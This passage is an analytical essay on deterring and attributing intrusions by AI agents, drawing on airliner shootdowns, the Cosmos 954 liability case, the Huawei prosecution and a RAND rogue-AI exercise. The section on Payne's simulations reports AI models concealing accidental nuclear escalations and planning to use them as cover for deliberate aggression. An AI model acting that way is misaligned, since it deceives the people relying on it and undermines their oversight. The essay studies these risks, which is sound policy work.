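In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted Girkin, Sergey Dubinskiy and Leonid Kharchenko of murder and sentenced them in their absence to life imprisonment. It acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov. According to the District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022), the missile came from a Russian-designed Buk launcher in a farm field near Pervomaiskyi. The court could not determine who had ordered the shot, or why, but it convicted the three men for their roles in obtaining and deploying the launcher.

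The court accepted that hitting an airliner might have been a mistake, but held that a mistake about the target did not remove the intent to kill. "A weapon is not fired by accident," it said (quoted in DutchNews.nl, 2022). An AI agent's break-in may involve no such intent, but the court's choice of defendants is still useful for AI cases because it shows that a court can hold people responsible for putting a dangerous system in place without knowing who or what triggered it.

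Soldiers of a state at war can sometimes claim immunity from prosecution for using their weapons. The court found that Russia had overall control of the separatists' self-declared republic from mid-May 2014, but the defendants couldn't claim this immunity because Russia denied that they belonged to its forces. If a home government disowns an AI red-line crossing, the developer may similarly be left without the protection that foreign courts give to states.

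None of the three is in a Dutch prison. Neither Russia nor Ukraine may extradite its own citizens (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *‘Russia and murder are the two keywords’*, 2022). A Russian court jailed Girkin in 2024, but for extremism, after he criticized how Russia was fighting its war in Ukraine. The District Court of The Hague (2022) also granted 306 compensation claims worth more than €16 million, or about €52,000 each. Dutch law allows the state to advance such money when the people convicted don't pay.

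In 2023 the international investigation team said it had strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved supplying the missile system, but not enough evidence to prosecute anyone else. Putin also has immunity in Dutch courts while he is president, as Радіо Свобода's *Суд визнав відповідальність Росії* noted on the twelfth anniversary of the shootdown.

Two international bodies ruled against Russia over MH17 in 2025. In May the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands that Russia had broken Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The article requires states to "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight." According to ICAO, this was the first time its Council had decided the substance of a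 dispute between member states.

In July the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the deaths. It thought the crew had most likely mistaken the plane for a military target, but criticized the lack of precautions to verify what the target was. It found that Russia's failure to cooperate or investigate had added to the relatives' suffering.

Russia has not accepted either ruling. It appealed the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice, where it hopes to show that the investigators and courts were biased, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026). It left the European human rights system in 2022. In September 2026 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the human rights court's parent body, was still looking for ways to make Russia pay what it owes under the court's judgments, according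 to EJIL: Talk!'s *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (2026). Russia has lost some standing, though. In November 2026 it did not run for a seat on ICAO's Council after Ukraine, the United States and European countries jointly opposed it, the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Украина и партнеры дожали* (2026).

Economic sanctions harmed Russia most. The European Union had hesitated to restrict Russia's banks and oil industry, but did so two weeks after MH17 was shot down. However, it imposed the sanctions because of the whole conflict in Ukraine, and in 2015 tied their removal to a ceasefire agreement. Admitting that it had supplied the missile would therefore not have ended the sanctions, and would have exposed Russia to claims for compensation.

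### Four other shootdowns

Korean Air Lines Flight 007 strayed far off course in September 1983 and crossed Soviet territory. A Soviet fighter shot it down near Sakhalin Island. The pilot said years later that he had recognized a civilian type of plane but thought it might be on a spy mission, so this is the least clear case of a mistake among the six. Moscow kept the flight recorders secret until after the Soviet Union collapsed.

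In October 2001, Ukrainian forces were firing at target drones during an exercise in Crimea when one of their long-range missiles hit Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, which was flying over the Black Sea from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk. Ukraine denied responsibility at first but accepted it about a week later. It paid compensation without admitting legal liability, and Ukrainian courts later rejected a claim from the airline.

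Ukraine International Flight 752 left Tehran in January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iran's air defense crews were expecting a counterattack. According to Iranian investigators, a missile unit had failed to realign its equipment after moving and mistook the plane for an incoming missile. For three days, Iran denied shooting the plane down. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and Britain, whose citizens were among the dead, later brought cases against Iran at the International Court of Justice and ICAO.

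The latest of the six is Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, which came under Russian fire near Grozny on December 25, 2024, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The damaged plane crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, and 29 of the 67 people on board survived. Putin apologized three days later for a "tragic incident" without admitting that Russia had hit the plane. He acknowledged in October 2025 that two Russian missiles had exploded near it.

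Russia and Azerbaijan announced a compensation agreement in April 2026 (Петрова, *Россия и Азербайджан договорились о компенсациях за крушение самолета AZAL*, 2026). In June a reporter asked Russia's deputy foreign minister whether all the payments had been made, and he answered only that the two sides had resolved all issues (Azernews, *Azerbaijan, Russia resolve all issues related to AZAL plane crash, official says*, 2026). In July Azerbaijan said it would soon restore the direct flights to Russia that it had suspended over the shootdown (The Moscow Times, *Azerbaijan and Russia to Restore Direct Flights Halted After Deadly Plane Crash*, 2026).

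| Flight and responsible state | Deaths | Admission | Penalty for individuals | Payment by the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007, Soviet Union, 1983 | 269 | Admitted firing after five days, but called the plane a spy flight | None | None |
| Iran Air 655, United States, 1988 | 290 | Admitted the error the same day | None | $61.8 million for Iranian families, in 1996 |
| Siberia Airlines 1812, Ukraine, 2001 | 78 | After about a week, without legal liability | The defense minister lost his post | $200,000 per victim, under agreements from 2003 |
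| MH17, Russia, 2014 | 298 | None | Three life sentences in absentia | None |
| Ukraine International 752, Iran, 2020 | 176 | "Human error," after three days | Iran sentenced ten military personnel to prison in 2023 | Iran offered $150,000 per victim |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, Russia, 2024 | 38 | Acknowledged its missiles after nine months | None announced | Agreement on compensation in April 2026 |

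### Why the responses differed

The number of deaths explains very little about how serious the consequences were. The shootdowns of 1983, 1988 and 2014 each killed between 269 and 298 people. The 1983 shootdown led to condemnation and short bans on Soviet flights, the 1988 one to a lawsuit and a settlement, and the 2014 one to heavy sanctions and more than a decade of legal action. The crash near Aktau killed far fewer people but damaged relations between Russia and Azerbaijan for more than a year.

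Admission fits the pattern of payments better. The states that admitted a mistake all paid, agreed to pay or offered to pay, while the Soviet Union in 1983 and Russia over MH17 neither admitted a mistake nor offered to pay. But a government that already wants to settle has a reason to admit its mistake, so the admission may not be what leads to payment. Admitting a mistake doesn't necessarily end the dispute either. Iran admitted its error within three days, punished its own soldiers and offered money, but four governments still took it to court.

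Prior relations probably matter most. Ukraine was on fairly good terms with both Russia and Israel in 2001, and within about two years it had agreed to pay. Russia and Azerbaijan, which are neighbors and major trading partners, settled over Flight 8243 in less than 16 months. The United States and Iran, which had no diplomatic relations, took more than seven years to settle. Russia under Putin denied any responsibility for MH17 but compromised over Flight 8243.

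Even that comparison is imperfect, because denial was much harder in 2024. Some passengers and crew survived, and the wreckage, which was full of holes, lay in Kazakhstan, outside Russia's control. Azerbaijan could also point to the MH17 rulings. Its president, Ilham Aliyev, said in July 2025 that his government was preparing an international case and was willing to wait ten years for justice, as the MH17 families had. The rulings may have made a settlement with Azerbaijan more attractive to Russia, even though Russia had paid nothing as a result of them.

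Evidence of recklessness seems to have influenced courts more than governments. The Vincennes was where it shouldn't have been, and a less advanced ship correctly identified Iran Air 655, but no American officer lost his rank. The victims' nationality also mattered, because the Netherlands and Australia had experienced prosecutors, powerful allies and enough money to pursue Russia over MH17 for more than a decade.

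No victim's government openly retaliated with military force in any of the six cases. (Some investigators suspected that Iran had ordered the December 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie as revenge for Iran Air 655, but the only person convicted was a Libyan intelligence officer.) This restraint, like Pakistan's after the BrahMos launch, offers some reassurance about AI crossings. But six cases are too few to distinguish between four or five possible explanations for it. Even four explanations, each either present or absent, could combine in 16 ways, and the record contains at most six of those combinations.

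### Could a harsher punishment have stopped the missiles?

Suppose a ship's captain would lose 100 if he held fire and a real attacker hit his ship, and would suffer a punishment of *C* if he shot down an airliner. If he thinks the chance of an attack is *h*, he does better by firing when

*h* × 100 > (1 − *h*) × *C*

If the captain thinks the odds of an attack are even, any punishment above 100 makes him hold fire. If he is 95 percent sure he is under attack, the punishment has to exceed 1,900. With a punishment that large, he would also hold fire against real attackers whenever he was less than 95 percent sure, so his government would lose more ships.

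The US Navy's recent penalties had given captains a reason to fire sooner. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Navy reprimanded the ship's captain for failing to defend it, and he retired. Under new rules, captains didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fogarty listed the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision. A captain in the Gulf in 1988 therefore knew that hesitating could end his career, and had no comparable example of a captain punished for firing too soon.

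Rogers's mistake was in his estimate of *h*, and his earlier staffing choices had made that estimate worse. He had moved his best air-defense officer to a seat beside him and left an inexperienced officer at the console meant to check incoming reports. Crist thought Rogers could not have foreseen the problem. But a navy could influence such choices by penalizing poor preparation, or a weak double check found in an exercise, because a captain can make them on an ordinary day, with more than four minutes to think.

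The decision to send the Buk launcher to Ukraine was probably even worse. Such launchers normally work with a separate radar and command vehicle, which give the crew more information about the traffic overhead. This one apparently operated alone beneath a busy airway. The crew had limited means of telling an airliner from a military transport, and whoever sent the launcher there could have known that. A developer makes a similar choice when it lets an AI agent act on its own without the monitoring that would catch a wrong assumption.

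### What changed afterwards

Several improvements involved no punishment. After the Korean airliner was shot down, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union set up better communication between their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific. Reagan also announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once the system was ready, which would make it much harder to stray off course. Ukraine stopped test-firing its long-range missiles for several years after 2001.

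After the loss of Iran Air 655, Fogarty recommended training crews with drones that flew like airliners and showing a plane's altitude on the main display, which the Vincennes's large screens could not do in real time. A sailor had checked the airline schedule but missed the flight, partly because of a time-zone difference and the darkness of the control room. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned new displays and psychological testing for operators. No American warship has shot down an airliner since. But in December 2024 USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class, mistakenly shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, so technical improvements haven't eliminated misidentification.

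Legal change has a less impressive record. ICAO's members adopted Article 3 bis in 1984, in response to the Korean shootdown, but four of the six shootdowns happened after it came into force in October 1998. The article prohibits governments from using weapons against airliners, and most of the governments responsible weren't trying to do that. It provided the legal basis for the case over MH17, so it has helped to establish responsibility even if it hasn't prevented mistakes.

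There have been too few shootdowns to show whether the article prevented any. The list contains two in the 15 years before the article came into force. At the same rate, there would have been three or four in the 28 years since. Even if the article had halved the rate, the chance of four or more would be about one in eight. The list also omits several smaller aircraft that armed groups shot down. Air traffic has grown severalfold since 1983, so the risk per flight may have fallen considerably for other reasons.

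Any effect of punishment on later crews is equally hard to find. Russia faced sanctions after 2014 and murder convictions in 2022, and its forces hit another airliner in 2024. This is a poor test of punishment in general, because Russia denied responsibility and protected the people involved. Iran could at least enforce the prison sentences it imposed on its own crews, but too little time has passed to judge their effect.

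Closing the airspace is more reliable because it keeps airliners away even from an inattentive missile crew. Three days before the loss of MH17, Ukraine had closed the area below 32,000 feet, but the airliner was flying at 33,000. The Dutch Safety Board concluded that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace completely, and counted 160 airliners that crossed the area on the day of the crash. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine closed all of its airspace to civilian flights, and nobody has shot down an airliner over the country since.

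Governments don't always learn this lesson in time. Iran kept Tehran's airport open in January 2020 while its missile crews waited for an American attack. Russia let a passenger jet approach Grozny in 2024 while drones were attacking the region. In September 2026, ICAO responded to Ukrainian statements about the safety of Russian airspace by repeating that every member state must protect civilian aircraft, according to *ИКАО* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet RT на русском.

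Airlines can also refuse to fly, and a threat of punishment may encourage them to. In 2024 a Canadian court found Ukraine International Airlines negligent for letting Flight 752 leave Tehran without properly assessing the danger, which exposed the airline to larger claims. The airline didn't fire the missile, but it had hours to consider the risk and decide whether to take off. An airline that expects to pay damages for a bad decision has a reason to cancel flights or take a longer route. A hospital or government agency can't avoid AI agents so easily, because the agents can reach its servers from almost anywhere unless it takes its services offline.

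## RAND's rogue-AI exercise and the claim that the AI acted alone

In spring 2025 RAND began a series of exercises in which participants played the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and responded to a cyberattack of unknown origin. RAND ran the same two-hour scenario four times with different participants. According to *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), current or former government officials filled 17 of the 50 seats, and analysts filled the rest.

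In the first half, the attack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. The second half took place a week later, when intelligence agencies had traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories, for no known reason.

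### Three suspects and three responses

Before they learned what was behind the attack, the participants mainly suspected China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If an AI had acted by itself, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The response depended mostly on attribution, because the United States could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its help.

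The participants wanted ways to trace an AI agent to its owner and to tell whether an attack was an accident. The two problems are separate, since tracing the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI did not by itself show what anyone there had intended.

Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised. These are mostly forms of denial.

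Four discussions summarized by note-takers can't show what a real cabinet would do, and Smith and colleagues present their report as an initial view. The participants planned for a Chinese attack and for an AI that nobody controlled, but the report does not describe a response to what may be the most likely case, in which the agent belongs to a Chinese company and Beijing says it never ordered the attack.

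A guilty government would have good reason to claim that the AI acted alone, because in RAND's exercise an attack by China meant preparing for war, while the same attack by a rogue AI meant asking China for help.

### How much the claim is worth

In *The First International Crisis of Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen describes a military version of the problem from the writer Nathan Leys. In 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian warplane near the Syrian border. In the hypothetical version, a Russian air-defense system instead shoots down a Turkish plane, and Russia blames a possible malfunction in its autonomous monitoring system. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty, but nobody outside Russia can verify Russia's explanation. Cohen concludes that autonomous weapons make it easier for leaders to deny what they have done. She adds that even a malfunction both sides accept as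 genuine could do enough damage to cause a crisis.

A government's claim that its AI acted alone should have little effect on the victim's judgment. Suppose there are 1,000 crossings by AI systems and governments ordered 200 of them. Governments say the AI acted alone in all 800 crossings they did not order and in 180 of the 200 they did. The claim is therefore false in 180 of 980 cases, so it lowers the chance that a crossing was deliberate only from 20 percent to about 18 percent.

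Now suppose the victim asks to examine the agent's logs, which record who started it, what instructions it received and what it did. Innocent governments agree 80 percent of the time and guilty ones 10 percent of the time. Of the 660 governments that open their logs, only 20 are guilty, or 3 percent. Of the 340 that refuse, 180 are guilty, or 53 percent. Opening the logs is much better evidence of innocence than claiming the AI acted alone, because it is harder for a guilty government to do.

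Refusal is still far from proof of guilt, since almost half of the governments that refuse are innocent. An innocent government may refuse because it doesn't want a rival to see how its best models work, or which flaws in other countries' software those models have found.

The victim's policy affects whether governments order crossings. Suppose a government would gain 10 by ordering a crossing, its AI has a 10 percent chance each year of crossing a line by itself, and victims always trace the agent to the right country. In the condition (*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*, *p* is now the chance of punishment after a deliberate crossing, and *q* is the 10 percent chance of an unchosen crossing multiplied by the chance that it is punished.

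| Policy | Punishment after a deliberate crossing | Punishment after an unchosen crossing | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgive every government that says its AI acted alone | 10% | 0% | More than 100 |
| Punish every crossing | 100% | 100% | More than 11.1 |
| Punish governments that refuse to open their logs | 90% | 20% | More than 11.4 |

Accepting every claim that an AI acted alone makes the penalty needed for deterrence nine times as large. Punishing only the governments that refuse to open their logs deters almost as well as punishing all of them, and it spares four out of five innocent governments.

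### Forged logs and honest ones

The log policy would work less well once governments got used to it, because a guilty government that expects to be forgiven for opening its logs will prepare false ones. If 60 percent of guilty governments could produce convincing forgeries, the necessary penalty would rise from 11.4 to about 26. Even when a government opened its logs, there would still be a 16 percent chance that the crossing was deliberate, only slightly below the original 20 percent.

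Developers could make forgery harder by depositing a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with an outside body. If anyone changed the logs later, they would no longer match the fingerprint. This wouldn't reveal logs that the developer had left out from the start, so inspectors would also need a way to check that the logs were complete, perhaps by comparing them with records of computer use.

Genuine logs can also be misleading. A government might encourage a developer to run persistent, poorly supervised agents on tasks that bring them close to a rival's networks, then wait for an intrusion. The logs would accurately show that nobody had ordered it. To detect this, the victim would have to investigate whether officials and the developer had taken proper care, including what they knew, which alarms they ignored and why the agent was running there. The agent's own logs would contain only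 some of that information.

An innocent government can also order the developer to shut down the model, hand over a list of everything the agent copied and help repair the damage. A guilty government would give up more by doing this if it ordered the intrusion to get the data or needs the model for its next operation. But the victim can't confirm that the government has destroyed every copy.

### Russia's unmarked troops in Crimea

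On February 27, 2014, armed men in uniforms without insignia seized the parliament building in Crimea, a region of Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin was asked on March 4 about the men blockading Ukrainian bases. He called them local self-defense forces and said anyone could buy a similar uniform in a shop. Russia annexed Crimea on March 18. On April 17, Putin acknowledged on television that Russian servicemen had backed the self-defense forces.

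Few foreign governments believed Putin's denial. Ukraine accused Russia of an invasion almost immediately, and the United States and the European Union imposed their first sanctions a month before he admitted it. But Russia completed the annexation in only 19 days, and meanwhile the denial gave other governments one more reason to hesitate. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because Ukraine's new government was weak and its allies were unwilling to fight for Crimea anyway.

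A denial can be useful even if nobody believes it, as long as it delays a response until the operation is over. An AI agent can copy a database in minutes, so a short delay might be enough.

Putin denied that the men were Russian soldiers, but photographs of their weapons and vehicles were good evidence that they were. A government that blames its AI can admit that the agent came from its territory and dispute only what officials intended, which photographs can't show. That denial could last much longer than the seven weeks Putin's did, as Russia's denials over MH17 have.

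### Do people blame a machine instead?

The excuse that an AI acted alone may be politically useful if it makes people less angry. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans, which varied how much a military system did without human control. When a mistake killed civilians, people blamed the drone operator less if the system had more autonomy. They also had less personal trust in the operator, although autonomy made little difference to how reliable they thought the system was.

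This only partly supports the worry about excuses. The participants were judging an operator, and they might be less lenient toward the government that bought the machine and decided where to use it. In some research on self-driving cars, greater autonomy led people to blame the manufacturer and the government more. People whose own hospital or power station was attacked might also be less forgiving than survey participants reading about a mistake.

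Another set of experiments on cars complicates the finding. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. If only one of them had made an error, people blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both had made errors, people blamed the machine less.

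If people judge governments similarly, blaming the AI will work best while the AI's error is the only one known. Evidence that an official ignored a warning would show that both the AI and the official had failed, and people would probably shift much of the blame back to the official. A government that relies on this excuse therefore has another reason to keep the logs secret.

### When nobody admits an accident

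Simulations in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) give reason to doubt the calculation's assumption that every innocent government would say its AI had acted alone. Payne had three AI models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. If a model chose a nuclear-level action, even a threat, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the software would replace it with one that was one to three steps more severe. Only the model whose action was replaced learned that the escalation was an accident.

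Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted the models to consider telling their opponents about the accidents, but none did. The opponents interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. GPT-5.2, for example, attributed an accident by Claude to a "consistent escalation bias."

Some models planned to exploit their own accidents. Gemini wrote that it would hold on to its gains by using the impression that it was reckless, and Claude wrote that an accident might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing." In two games, GPT-5.2 chose a severe step short of an all-out nuclear attack, and an accident turned it into one. Both attacks came on the last turn, so an explanation would have been too late.

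The design of the games probably encouraged silence and suspicion. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, so a model had little to gain by admitting an accident. The software also showed each model its opponent's largest unannounced escalations, apparently including accidental ones, under the heading "significant past deceptions." The models' makers have since released better ones, and 21 games is a small sample. Still, Kennedy's advisers made the same mistake about the U-2 shot down over Cuba.

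Real governments have their own reasons to keep quiet about an AI system that is out of control. Admitting it is embarrassing, invites claims for compensation and reveals a weakness to rivals. Ukraine in 2001 and Iran in 2020 both spent days denying that they had shot down an airliner before they admitted a mistake.

If innocent governments often say nothing, the claim of an accident becomes more suspicious. Suppose that only half of the 800 innocent governments in the earlier example claim an accident, along with the same 180 guilty ones. A government that makes the claim then has a 31 percent chance of being guilty, up from 20 percent before it spoke. An honest government that admits an accident would therefore look guiltier, unless it also opened its logs. Governments could help prevent this by agreeing in advance that everyone will report accidents, as the United States and the Soviet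 Union did for nuclear weapons in 1971.

### Cosmos 954 and liability without fault

Countries could also agree to stop arguing about intent and make each one pay for the damage its AI systems do. The 1972 Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects does this for satellites that fall to earth. Article II makes the launching country "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground, which is a form of strict liability. The launching country is liable even if a private company owns the satellite. A similar treaty for AI would therefore make home governments pay for the acts of private developers. (For damage in orbit, the convention still requires fault.)

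In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada. Canada's statement of claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), reports that searchers found debris in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered pieces were radioactive, and some were lethal.

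Canada complained that Moscow had given no warning of the satellite's return. On the day of the crash, Canadian officials asked urgent questions about the reactor. The Soviet ambassador told them to expect only minor local pollution and offered to send specialists, but Moscow's first written reply took eight weeks, and a more useful one took another ten.

The search and cleanup cost almost C$14 million. According to *After the Fall*, an article in McGill University's law journal, Canada claimed only about C$6 million because it left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. In April 1981, more than three years after the crash, the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without expressly admitting liability.

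Canada had to show whose satellite it was, but not why it had come down. Showing ownership was easy because the Soviet Union admitted the satellite was its own and one fragment had Cyrillic lettering. Canada also had to argue that radioactive debris in a near-empty region counted as damage to property. It might be similarly difficult to argue that an AI agent caused damage by copying government files, because the convention defines damage as death, injury, or harm to property.

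According to LegaCarta's *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects*, Cosmos 954 was the only case up to 2005 in which countries had applied the convention's liability rules. Canada also argued that absolute liability had become a general principle of law for very dangerous activities. No tribunal ruled on this argument because the case was settled. If a court accepted it, the principle might extend to some uses of AI without a new treaty.

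### Rewards for lying and for silence

If a government owes the same compensation for deliberate and accidental crossings, it gains nothing by lying about which one occurred. But compensation depends on the victim's loss, which may be smaller than the attacker's gain. A government that gains 10 from stolen files and pays 6 for the damage has reason to steal again. Liability without fault therefore works better against sabotage than against spying, unless deliberate crossings carry an extra penalty.

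An extra penalty for deliberate crossings again gives governments a reason to lie, though a smaller one. Suppose the total penalty for a deliberate crossing is 30. If accidents carry no penalty, a successful lie saves the government 30. If every crossing requires at least 20 in compensation, the lie saves only 10. Compensation then deters a government that would gain 10 from the crossing, even if everyone believes its excuse, as long as victims trace more than half of all crossings to the right country.

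With a 10 percent yearly chance of an accident, an honest government would expect to pay 2 a year even if it had supervised its developers properly. Making it pay still rewards care, as strict liability does for companies, and is much milder than treating an accident as an attack. The Soviet Union could pay Canada without admitting anything, and neither side had to threaten the other.

The more serious objection is that punishment could discourage governments from reporting intrusions by their AI agents. Victims may never notice such an intrusion, whereas Soviet officials could not have hidden a satellite that fell on Canada, and the United States offered to help within minutes of its reentry. If victims would discover only 30 percent of intrusions by themselves, a government that reports one faces a penalty of 20, while a government that says nothing faces an expected penalty of 6.

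Reducing the payment to 5 for governments that report promptly would make reporting cheaper than staying silent. But a government that had ordered a crossing worth 10 could then report it as an "accident," pay 5 and keep the difference. A surcharge for concealment avoids this problem. If a government that knew about an intrusion and hid it had to pay more than 67 when the victim found out, reporting would be cheaper for every government, and a guilty one that reported would still pay 20 for a crossing worth 10.

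Proving that officials hid an intrusion should usually be easier than proving that they ordered it, because an email or meeting record may show when they learned of it. But officials can report only what their developers tell them. In the Medicare case, a surcharge on the US government would have made a difference only if it had known about the intrusion or had required OpenAI to report it.

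## The Huawei case: punishing foreign companies and executives

If a government can't get another country to control its AI developers, it could punish those developers directly, or punish the executives who run them. The executives decide how much to spend on monitoring and when a model is ready to run. The best-known attempt to punish a foreign technology company and one of its executives is the American case against Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecommunications equipment.

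### A presentation in Hong Kong

Skycom was a Hong Kong company that worked mainly in Iran. Huawei told its banks that Skycom was just a local partner, but Huawei controlled it, and Skycom's staff used Huawei email addresses. According to the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, Skycom made about $100 million in US dollar transactions through one international bank between 2010 and 2014. At least some of this money supported work in Iran that broke American sanctions.

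After Reuters reported on the connection, Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, met an executive of the bank in August 2013. She said she was using an interpreter in order to be precise. Her slides described Huawei's relationship with Skycom as "normal business cooperation." She also said that Huawei had sold its Skycom shares, but it had transferred them to another company it controlled. The bank kept Huawei as a customer.

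Prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Huawei with 16 crimes, including the theft of trade secrets from American companies, and charged Meng with four counts of fraud and conspiracy. The conduct was deliberate, which is easier to prosecute than negligence. Meng had a file of suggested talking points that closely matched what she told the bank. If an AI agent broke into a computer system, prosecutors would probably find no such file, and would have to show that an executive had ignored a risk that experts still disagree about.

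### Two Canadians in Chinese jails

Canadian police arrested Meng at Vancouver airport on December 1, 2018, at the request of the United States. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, the former diplomat Michael Kovrig and the businessman Michael Spavor, and accused them of spying. The next day President Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in Meng's case if it helped him get a trade deal with China, which gave Beijing reason to think her release was negotiable.

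Meng fought extradition for almost three years while under house arrest in Vancouver. In September 2021 she signed an agreement in which she accepted that she had knowingly made false statements (US Department of Justice, *Huawei CFO Wanzhou Meng Admits to Misleading Global Financial Institution*). She didn't plead guilty or pay a fine. The United States withdrew its extradition request, and China freed Kovrig and Spavor as she left Canada (DW, *Huawei's Meng leaves Canada after US deal*, 2021). The Justice Department dropped the charges for good in December 2022 (Hong Kong Free Press, 2022).

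The agreement doesn't mention the two Canadians, but the timing makes a connection very likely. Although the United States had asked for the arrest, China retaliated mainly against Canada, which had acted on an extradition treaty. Any country that arrests an AI executive on another government's behalf would run a similar risk, so a government trying to deter red-line crossings can't count on much help from other countries.

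### What changed at Huawei

The United States also put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, so suppliers needed a license to sell it American technology. The government cited both national security and alleged crimes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Huawei fraud trial set to begin over Iran dealings*. In 2020 the government extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made with American equipment, which cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactured its best chips.

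The controls hurt Huawei far more than the prosecution did. The company sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, and its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. But it found substitutes for much of what it had lost. In 2023 it launched a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip, and by 2024 its revenue was 862 billion yuan, close to the record of 891 billion in 2020.

There is little sign that any of this made Huawei more honest. Skycom had ceased to exist by 2017, before Meng's arrest, so the arrest can't explain why that arrangement ended. Huawei made Meng one of its three rotating chairs in 2022. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip in one of Huawei's AI processors, which suggests that somebody had got around the controls.

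Global News' *China's Huawei faces potential January 2026 trial in U.S. criminal case* reported that settlement talks had reached an impasse. The trial began in September 2026, and a prosecutor told the jury that a top executive's deal with the government would seal the company's fate, according to Law360's *Feds' NY RICO Case Against Huawei Packs A Punch, Jury Told*. If the prosecutor meant Meng's deal, the agreement that let her go home at least helped the case against Huawei.

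The jury convicted Huawei on November 24 (Freifeld, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*, 2026), more than 13 years after the meeting in Hong Kong. It found the company guilty on ten counts but acquitted it of racketeering conspiracy, and the court has yet to set the penalties (EconoTimes, *Brooklyn Jury Convicts Huawei on 10 Counts, Acquits It of Racketeering Conspiracy*, 2026). Huawei still rejects the charges, and China calls the case suppression of a Chinese company (The Dispute Index, *Huawei's US conviction*, 2026).

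The blacklist gave Huawei little reason to reform, because a company that a government considers a security risk can't get off the list by telling its banks the truth. In the condition (*p* − *q*) × *C* > *G*, *p* and *q* were almost equal. The controls may still have been useful as denial, since whatever Huawei's managers decided, they made it harder for the company to get advanced chips.

### Which tools could reach a careless executive?

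Asset freezes, travel bans and denial of market access don't usually require proof of intent, but indictments and extradition, which could put an executive in prison, usually do.

| Tool | What a government has to show | Could an accidental crossing be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Asset freeze | Responsibility for a serious cyber incident | Possibly |
| Travel ban | Usually little more than that the visit is unwelcome | Yes |
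| Indictment | Usually intent or knowledge | Only under a law that punishes carelessness |
| Extradition | A serious crime in both countries, and usually a treaty | Only if both countries punish the same carelessness |
| Denial of market access | A security risk or a breach of product rules | Yes, but it mainly affects the company |

**Asset freezes.** A 2015 American executive order lets the government freeze the assets of people responsible for foreign cyber activity that has the "purpose or effect" of causing certain serious harms, such as disrupting critical infrastructure. The word "effect" might cover an accident, although President Obama issued the order with hackers in mind. Australia can freeze a person's assets if its foreign minister is satisfied that the person has caused a significant cyber incident. It first used this power in 2024, against a Russian it blamed for stealing data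 from the health insurer Medibank. The intrusion into the Medicare portal was probably too minor to qualify under either country's rules. An Australian freeze would also have little effect on an American executive whose money is in California.

**Travel bans.** Travel bans are the easiest punishment to justify legally because governments can refuse entry to foreigners on very broad grounds. But one country's ban is mostly an inconvenience. STARTTS's *Targeted sanctions* points out that a ban can severely restrict someone's travel if several countries impose it together.

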